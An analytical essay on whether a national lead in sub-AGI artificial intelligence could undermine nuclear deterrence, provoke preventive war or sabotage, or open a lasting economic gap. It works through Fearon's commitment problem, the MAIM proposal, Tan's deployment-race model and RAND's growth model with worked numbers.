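In the 1960s, US defence secretary Robert McNamara set a high standard for nuclear deterrence. Payne (2023), in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, quotes him as wanting to be able to destroy, for example, 30% of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and 150 cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* gives the share of the population as 20 to 25%. According to Payne, every administration since the mid-1970s has used other standards.

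Others think far less would be enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2010), an American think tank, quotes and criticises the view that ten to a hundred surviving warheads should deter any rational leader from attacking cities. Ten warheads could kill more people than any country has ever lost in a war.

The attacker's task depends heavily on how few warheads it must leave intact. China has about 620 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy more than 98% of them to leave fewer than ten, but only about 84% to leave fewer than a hundred. Against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, the figures are 99.4% and 94.4%. The real task could be easier, particularly against China, because surviving warheads are useless without launchers and working communications.

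Perhaps no fixed level of retaliation is always enough to deter an attack, since a level that works in a quiet year may not work in a crisis. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, an early Cold War critique of small deterrent forces, warned that Soviet leaders might strike despite expecting to lose 10 million people if they thought waiting would be worse for them.

China's history suggests that a government can be safe with much less than assured retaliation. Wu Riqiang, in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", and Wu infers that China's own standard for effective deterrence is very low. But perhaps no country wanted to attack China in those years, in which case the lack of an attack is weak evidence that its deterrent worked.

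In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, takes this as evidence that a little doubt about whether a first strike would succeed isn't always enough to deter one. He thinks the superpowers began to believe China could retaliate only after it deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the DF-3, in the mid-1970s.

Winter-Levy describes a similar disagreement among American strategists. Many academics think that once a large retaliation is possible, reducing its size has little value. US policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, and on that view losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

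This is a problem for Fearon's account because it means an attacker could benefit from AI without a perfect strike or a perfect defence. In a crude version of his auction, a government accepts a risk of nuclear war as long as the risk multiplied by the expected loss is smaller than what it stands to gain. If AI cut the expected loss from twenty cities to two, that government could accept ten times the risk for the same gain. Real leaders probably don't think about cities this way, and the first city may matter far more than the twentieth. But if they do so even partly, a partial improvement in first-strike forces or missile defence would give the country ahead in AI more bargaining power in a crisis.

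### Wars below the nuclear threshold

A country whose nuclear weapons deter invasion can still lose conflicts abroad. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough. The United States couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and probably couldn't over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect the side with better conventional forces to win most conflicts of this kind. On this view, a country that lost the race for AGI could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

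This is the main objection to the claim that nuclear weapons make a lead in AI much less valuable, and Fearon accepts part of it. He thinks AI could help a state win territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't regard as vital. Perry World House also thinks nuclear weapons protect only a state's core interests. These gains would fall short of military dominance, but a series of them could change which country has the most influence in a region.

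Nuclear deterrence might make small wars more likely. If two countries are sure that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. It is in tension with Fearon's auction, in which the weaker side gets its leverage from the danger that a small war will become a nuclear one. The smaller that danger is, the more a conventional advantage should be worth.

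No war has yet tested whether nuclear weapons limit what a large lead in AI can win. Horowitz says that even AI's effect on nuclear stability is too new to judge from evidence, so earlier conflicts have to serve as a guide.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India fought for more than two months to recover them. It used artillery and aircraft but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew under pressure from India's military and the United States.

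The paradox explains how the war began better than how it ended. Pakistan, which had weaker conventional forces, may have expected nuclear weapons to limit India's response. India's conventional superiority helped it regain the heights, but India took nothing more. Fear of nuclear war was probably one reason, although India also wanted the support of foreign governments.

India was less restrained in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck what it called militant camps, including some deep inside Pakistan. The two countries then exchanged missile, drone and air attacks for several days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Nuclear deterrence did not prevent a larger air war than the one in 1999. But neither side took territory, and it's hard to name a political concession that India won through its greater strength.

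Ukraine provides evidence for both sides. Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep NATO troops out of the war, which left Russia free to use its much larger conventional forces against a country without nuclear weapons. Those forces still failed to take Kyiv in 2022. Goldstein and Salib's expectation that the stronger side will win therefore looks too simple, at least when the weaker side is determined and has wealthy backers.

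In June 2025 Ukraine also attacked part of Russia's nuclear force, using smuggled drones to destroy strategic bombers on their airfields. Moscow had long said that a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response. The attack shows that a government can ignore a nuclear warning, hit targets of great military value, and not suffer a nuclear attack in return. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the operation as part of a wider failure of deterrence, but that conclusion seems too broad, because Russia kept its silos and submarines and faced no threat of conquest.

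A state with a large lead in AI might hope to win a limited war quickly and stop before its rival felt desperate. But a rival that was losing badly might use nuclear threats to force a halt. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two scholars who declared in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending now think conventional wars have made this kind of coercion more likely.

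Taiwan could be a particularly dangerous case. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He also lists Taiwan among the places where nuclear powers may care enough to risk nuclear war. AI could determine who won the first battles there, but the loser would still have to choose between accepting defeat and making a nuclear threat.

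## The case that fear of falling behind is the main danger

A government doesn't have to be right about AI to start a war over it. If China's leaders came to believe that an American lead would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack before that happened, even if Fearon is right that it never would. That would be a preventive war. (In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, the attacker thinks its enemy is about to strike. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.)

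### What leaders believe

In the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that how fast AGI approaches, and what it would really do, matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect. He defines AGI as AI that can improve itself, but his point applies just as well to weaker AI, because a frightened government may not wait to find out which kind its rival has.

Mueller doesn't think this makes war likely. For war to break out, AI would have to give leaders a reason to attack, and deterrence would have to fail, which it rarely does between great powers. China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy its work, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The worrying cases are ones like Japan in 1941, when desperation led a government into a disastrous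 war.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely enough that China's beliefs about the threat would roughly match the facts. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, China may be less afraid than American writers assume.

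But good spying only helps if somebody knows the facts. A retired American general told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. None of the experts they interviewed felt confident predicting what would happen. A foreign government would find it harder still to judge how close an American system was to threatening its deterrent.

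Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do. He admits that the US government has limited influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies can attract investment by making large claims.

### Ambiguity or speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A government that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tends to assume the worst. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

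Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer, provided governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got. AGI might then help them forecast how a crisis would unfold and avoid misreading each other. That condition is hard to meet. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and a close race gives every state more reason for secrecy. Her argument also offers little reassurance about AI short of AGI, because she thinks the period before AGI is the dangerous one, and she expects it to last 15 to 30 years.

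Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger. In the same collection, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thought, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene.

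Both could be right, because they mostly describe different routes to war. Better information would help with the misunderstandings Kreps describes, but it wouldn't reassure a government that already knows it is about to become much weaker.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a deal that would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon pointed out that fear of future weakness doesn't explain a war unless we also know why the two sides didn't make that deal. One explanation is that the rising state can't commit to a deal, because whatever it promises now, it can demand more once it is stronger.

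Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to its holder this year and 1 next year. If they fight, the winner keeps it from then on. One state is declining, so its chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 this year to 0.1 next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins.

The declining state can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from fighting now. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so its rival would not need to offer it anything then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks.

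Both states could do better with a deal than with a war. The rival can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war. If the declining state kept the whole prize this year and 0.55 of it next year, it would get 1.55 and its rival 0.45. But next year the rival would have no reason to hand over the 0.55, so the two states fight even though both know all the numbers.

Now suppose war costs the declining state 1 instead of 0.1. Fighting this year is then worth only 0.6, so the state does better by keeping the peace if its rival leaves it more than 0.6 of the prize this year.

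Nuclear retaliation makes war more damaging in this way. If the country ahead in AI can still destroy an attacker's cities, a preventive war against it makes little sense. So a secure second strike helps protect the leader from a frightened rival, as well as the rival from the leader.

How much a possible loss deters a government depends on how much it values the prize, though. A government that expects its state to cease to exist might value the prize ten times as highly, and a loss of 1 would then deter it no more than a loss of 0.1 did before. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that governments this frightened might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking. The example also suggests that a government would look for an attack too small to bring nuclear retaliation.

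### Gradual and abrupt gains

The size of the fall is crucial. If the declining state's chance of winning dropped only from 0.8 to 0.7, a war next year would still be worth 0.6 to it. Its rival would have to offer at least that much to avoid one, so peace could be worth up to 1.6, more than the 1.5 from fighting now. With these numbers, a peaceful deal is possible whenever next year's chance is at least 0.6. (A small fall every year for decades is less reassuring, because the losses add up.)

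In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power are behind several apparently different kinds of war, including preventive and pre-emptive ones. This finding supports Brundage's worry about speed and weakens Kreps's hope that clarity would bring peace. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. As the British learned more about Hitler's aims, they became more certain they would rather fight him than give him what he wanted.

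Most military gains from AI short of AGI would probably be gradual by this standard, because a country would have to build the weapons. Even Pimpale, who thinks a first-strike capability is attainable, allows two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a working force. That gives a rival a little time to build more weapons or negotiate. An abrupt gain is more plausible when nothing has to be built, such as when better AI extracts more from intelligence a country already has. But a rival might not notice such a gain, and the danger would then come from the rival suspecting one, perhaps wrongly.

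Powell also describes how a slow shift could lead to war. If keeping up a deterrent year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat, a state may prefer to fight. That could matter if income from AI let one country force another into an arms race it couldn't afford.

### Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

A country ahead in AI could try promising not to use its lead to destroy other states. Patell and Guest, who examine how the United States might do this, identify two obstacles. The penalty for breaking a promise may look small beside the gains from dominance, especially if AI has made the country much richer by then. And the people who made the promise may leave office, or change their minds once they have the power to break it.

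These obstacles are worst when a rival is sure that the United States will get overwhelming power. But a rival would probably doubt whether such power was possible, whether the United States was on course to get it, and whether an American government would use it to destroy other states. If it gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a one-in-eight chance of the outcome it feared. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest are writing about AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Reassuring rivals about weaker AI should be easier because they have less to fear from it.

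Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the main costs of racing. But *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and concludes that the probability is low. It finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

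That fits the worked example. A country with a temporary monopoly is also a declining state, because it expects others to catch up.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of falling behind could keep the peace. They expect any major power to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. If every country expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

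Their ladder of escalation begins with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to state in advance which actions they would respond to and how, put large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would also discourage countries from fortifying data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences kept both superpowers vulnerable.

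*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because an AI project becomes threatening gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

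The first objection is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly mean disrupting one project, which should be easier. Deciding when to act would still be a problem, and could lead either side to attack too early.

Mueller also argues that the sabotage itself would be hard to deter. A country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to damage a stronger one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, but it might not know who had attacked it. Mueller doubts that anyone could easily make the large, mostly private American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China.

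MAIM is poorly suited to AI short of AGI because it assumes an exceptional project that a rival can identify and disable. AI that does office work, programming and engineering would run in data centres across the economy, and much of its military value would come from factories and armed forces using it well. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run everyday services, but those services could be helping a rival make missiles more cheaply.

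*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an enemy's new weapons. This approach doesn't require anyone to identify when AI becomes intolerable, so it suits gradual progress better.

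### A model in which disaster doesn't deter

Fear of losing might also make countries deploy AI they know is unsafe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race between two states. "Pre-emption" here means deploying AGI before the other side does, not attacking it.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each state if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

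- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. The severity of the disaster therefore has no effect on the choice.

Suppose that deploying an AI system first costs a state 10, and that the system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first state gains 100 and the second gains nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer damage of 200. The first state then expects to lose 60 and the second expects to lose 100, so it is rational to deploy a system that is expected to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

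If neither state deployed, neither would lose anything. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one state waits, its rival will go first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this kind of assumption, since one country's actions can affect whether its rival races.

Other assumptions fail more clearly for AI short of AGI. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but weaker AI would probably spread, leaving the second state with a substantial share. In the numerical example, a 40% share is enough to remove any advantage from going first. The model also assumes that a failure hurts both states equally. If a military deployed an unreliable planning system, most of the damage might fall on its own forces, and that risk would be a reason to wait.

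Tan also assumes that the winner of an AGI race faces no second strike, which Fearon disputes. Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much this assumption matters. In that standoff, a state that waits survives, so the expected damage no longer cancels out. With the same numbers and a 50% chance that a first strike succeeds, the prize would have to be worth more than 220 to justify attacking, while in the AGI race anything above 20 would justify deploying. Doubling the damage raises the first threshold to 420 and leaves the second at 20.

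So the model gives little reason to expect war over weaker AI, but it helps explain how governments might rush unreliable AI into service, particularly if they wrongly believe that the winner will take everything.

### Three nuclear precedents

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it knew this wouldn't last. This is the position in which *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers a preventive attack most tempting. The government never attacked, though some prominent people called for war or for threatening it, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues describe as ordinarily a staunch pacifist.

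Moral and political objections were part of the reason, but the monopoly was also less useful than it sounds. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948. A military study in May 1949 concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities wouldn't by itself force a surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. In July 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The Soviet government had responded to the American monopoly by building its own bomb rather than starting a war to stop the United States from building more.

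In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help restrain China or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. State Department analysts were calmer, and argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that an attack might miss some facilities and would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October.

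This case supports Mueller's emphasis on beliefs. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so nuclear deterrence can't explain the decision. American officials' expectations about the effects of a Chinese bomb mattered a great deal, and the less alarmed view prevailed.

Israel did attack in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The Israeli government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb, and wanted to strike before it started operating, since bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran. The target was a single building, and Israel lost no aircraft. The attack was close to the worked example's case of a war that does the attacker little harm, and the reactor's approaching start-up made waiting look worse.

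None of the three cases involved a preventive attack on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The cases suggest that such an attack on the United States or China over AI is unlikely, and that a fearful government would be more tempted by a small, deniable action. But three cases can't establish a rule, and none of these governments thought it was about to lose a nuclear deterrent it already had.

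Osirak also shows that a successful attack can fail to stop a weapons programme. Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer. Iraq had no bomb by 1991, when war and then inspections ended the effort. An AI programme could be harder to stop than a reactor, because copies of its models and the knowledge of how to build them could survive the loss of a data centre. A country whose data centre was attacked would also have good reason to hide whatever it built next.

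## Whether AI income can open a lasting gap between economies

A lead in AI is more threatening if the income from it keeps widening the gap between two economies. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built its model of decisive economic advantage to find the conditions under which a lead in AI would grow rather than fade the way America's lead in semiconductors did.

### How much growth it takes

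If two economies start the same size and the follower grows by 2% a year, the leader's growth rate determines how far ahead it gets.

| Leader's growth per year | Size after 10 years, relative to the follower | Size after 20 years | Years to a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.21 times | 1.47 times | 237 |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 61 |
| 28.4% | 10 times | 100 times | 20 |

The last row shows RAND's benchmark for extreme dominance. Reaching it would take about 26 percentage points of extra growth every year for two decades, which no large economy has come close to.

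A country could outspend a rival on arms with a much smaller gap. At a cost-exchange ratio of 10, a tenfold gap in income would be roughly enough if both countries spent the same share of their income on the contest. But even a tenfold gap would take about 30 years to open if one economy grew 10% a year and the other 2%.

The gap also stays small if the rival gets the same benefits a little later. Pimpale estimates that China is seven months behind in AI. If AI added two percentage points to each country's annual growth, but seven months later in China, the gap would be only about 1%. If it added 26 points, the gap would still be only 14%. The gap keeps widening only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than its rival.

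### The parts of RAND's model

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single product using capital, people and AI agents, and the agents can do any job a person can. RAND tracks four gaps between the blocs:

- x, the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI;
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour adds to each bloc's workforce;
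- h, the gap in hardware for running AI, such as chips, data centres and power;
- k, the gap in other capital per worker.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Together they give the income gap, y:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here α is capital's share of income. RAND runs the model with two kinds of capital market. In the fast kind, investment follows productivity immediately, so k and the income gap both equal x + z. In the slow kind, k closes a fraction δ of its remaining distance to y each year, where δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

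The other three gaps change each year by these amounts:

- technology: φ + λ₁x + βz
- deployment: ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h)
- hardware: ψ + μy + λ₃h

The τ term applies only when z is larger than h, which means the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware lead allows. In that case h also replaces z in the technology line and in the income gap, because a country gains nothing from AI it can't run.

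| Symbol | Meaning | Values in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | Yearly wear on capital | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| λ₁ | Whether a technology gap widens by itself (positive) or closes (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a lead in using AI improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
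| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | How productive an AI agent is compared with a person (part of z) | 1 to 16 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

The model contains three feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up AI research, so an existing technology gap widens. RAND calls this an intelligence explosion, and it corresponds to a positive λ₁. In the second, the development flywheel, wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and the improvements lead to wider use. In the third, income from AI pays for more hardware, which lets the leader run more AI, learn more from it and earn more.

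### Growing a lead without self-improving AI

The second and third loops matter most for AI short of AGI because they can work even if technology steadily leaks to the follower. RAND derives a condition for each.

If hardware is plentiful, a lead grows when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side measures the strength of the flywheel, and the right side measures how fast the technology and deployment gaps close on their own. Suppose the technology gap would shrink by 15% a year and the deployment gap by 20%, so the right side is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, which makes the left side 0.01, but grows if both are 0.2, which makes it 0.04.

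But the lead doesn't necessarily grow fast. With those last numbers, a 10% lead in income would become a lead of roughly 18% after twenty years. In RAND's terms that is a decisive economic advantage, but a rival might hardly notice it.

If hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, the condition becomes

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Now the leader's income has to buy hardware faster than its hardware and technology leads fade. If the technology gap again loses 15% a year, the hardware gap loses 20%, and μ is 0.05, the lead grows only if β is above 0.45. That requires a lot of learning from experience. A leader whose AI gave it twice its rival's effective labour would have to improve its technology by more than a third each year, relative to the rival's, just from using it.

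Slow capital markets delay the growth of the income gap, but they don't stop a lead that would otherwise keep growing.

### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The follower was on course to catch up in only 20% to 24% of runs, however long the head start lasted.

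The length of the head start had more effect on the size of the gap. A hundredfold income gap opened within twenty years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62% of runs with a two-year head start and fast capital. At a hundredfold gap, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire national income to match one year of that spending.

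In the other runs where the lead grew, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. Steady growth of 4% a year against 2% would have produced a bigger gap.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included self-improving technology. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 on the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely acts alone for long because a leader that keeps using more AI soon runs short of hardware. RAND's median time to reach the gap was about 14.5 years without self-improvement and 10 years with it.

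RAND modeled a package of measures that followers could take to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement but only 12% of cases with it. The model doesn't cover how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions.

### How much the assumptions decide

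The share of runs with a hundredfold gap depends on the ranges RAND chose, above all the range for λ₁, so it isn't the probability of such a gap. RAND drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws, or 2,500, assumed that a technology gap widens by itself. In those draws any lead must keep growing, because a positive λ₁ makes the right side of the flywheel condition negative. Most of the growing leads therefore follow from the assumed values of λ₁.

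About 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted all of RAND's other ranges but gave self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of half.

The bottom of the range for λ₁ has some basis in history, since studies of how quickly research loses its value suggest that technology leads shrink by about 15% a year. The top is much more speculative. RAND starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is worth a doubling of computing power every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. It then assumes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader:

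0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

RAND rounds this down to 0.5, but the model seems to use the result in the wrong place. The calculation gives a fixed amount by which the gap would widen each year, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. Starting from a technology gap of 0.5, adding 0.5 a year gives a gap of 5.5 after ten years, or a ratio of about 245 to 1. Compounding at a rate of 0.5 gives a gap of 74, or a ratio with 33 digits. Adding a fixed 0.5 a year would still produce a hundredfold ratio in about eight years, but only if the rival did not automate its own research during that time.

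RAND acknowledges that there is no evidence for the values of β and ρ. The middle of the range for β implies that a leader with twice its rival's effective labour would improve its technology relative to the rival's by 41% a year from experience alone, which seems high for a typical case.

Some of RAND's modeling choices work against the leader. Leads in deployment and hardware always shrink unless something adds to them, yet 82 runs still reached a hundredfold gap. But the model leaves out explicit trade between the blocs. RAND notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, some gaps that grow forever in the current model would level off, though possibly at a very large size.

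### If AI cannot replace everyone

Even those 82 runs involve AI that can do every job, so they aren't really about AI short of AGI. In an appendix, RAND replaces this assumption with one in which AI is only a partial substitute for people. Let A be the amount of AI labour per human worker, measured in human equivalents. In the main model, each worker's effective labour is 1 + A. In the appendix it is

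(1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol σ stands for how easily AI labour can replace human labour. If σ is infinite, ε is 1 and the formula goes back to 1 + A.

Extra AI labour can add more or less to effective labour when AI is a partial substitute for human workers than when it is a perfect one, depending on how much work AI already does. Suppose AI does as much work as a tenth of the human workforce. A 10% increase in AI labour then adds about 0.9% to effective labour if AI is a perfect substitute, but 2.4% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2. Once AI does ten times as much work as people, the same increase adds 9.1% with perfect substitution and 7.6% with σ at 2. RAND therefore makes no general claim about whether partial substitution makes a decisive lead more or less likely, and it reports no simulations with partial substitution.

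RAND's finding that AI matters more as countries use more of it holds only when σ is above 1. Below 1, production needs both people and AI, and human work becomes the bottleneck. For example, suppose AI does half of all work for free, but every product still needs people to do the other half. If all the workers move to that half, output doubles, and adding more AI to the first half won't raise it further. To raise output a hundredfold this way, AI would have to do 99% of the work, which AI short of AGI by definition can't do.

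AI could also raise output by inventing better tools for the workers who remain. That would get around the ceiling, but growth would then depend on how much AI speeds up research in general and on whether rivals could keep copying the results.

The model gives only weak support for a huge income gap from AI short of AGI. It does show that a lead can keep growing without self-improvement, and a much smaller gap could still help pay for an arms race.

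### AI and output so far

AI has had little effect on the size of the American economy so far, and most of the effect economists can measure comes from building data centres rather than using AI. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported.

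The gain was about 0.6%, including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom. A country growing two percentage points a year faster than its rival would gain that much in about four months. The gain also came from extra spending rather than higher productivity, so it could reverse if the boom ended. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

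Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find small effects on productivity so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and think most of the recent pickup began before today's AI could have caused it. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from working people and machines harder. It rose 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity rose about 2.5%. One year of such data is noisy, but it doesn't look like the start of explosive growth.

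These numbers are a poor guide to the next ten years because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues think large, lasting productivity gains are likely. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to have their full effect. The figures also cover only the United States, and even a large American gain wouldn't open a gap with China if China gained just as much.

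The best support for RAND's reinvestment loop comes from investment. RAND's range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* expects the United States to spend $10.3 trillion on its buildout between 2025 and 2032. That works out at about 3.6% of GDP a year, well inside RAND's range.

But the loop only works if income from AI pays for the next round of hardware, and much of the current spending is based on expected future demand. The boom also hasn't spread to other kinds of investment, as it would if AI were making the whole economy more productive. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on building factories, which a country would need to turn AI into weapons, fell by 22% in a year after adjusting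 for costs.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Since so much depends on λ₁, the most useful evidence would be a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, measured this and found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. An index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points per month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, and Google credited the newest model's unusually high score to more investment and computing power.

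Taken at face value, those two rates would mean a 30% speed-up, and a few months of data can't rule out that it's real. But RAND's upper limit assumes progress becomes four times as fast. With 1.3 in place of 4, the same formula gives about 0.05, a tenth of the limit.

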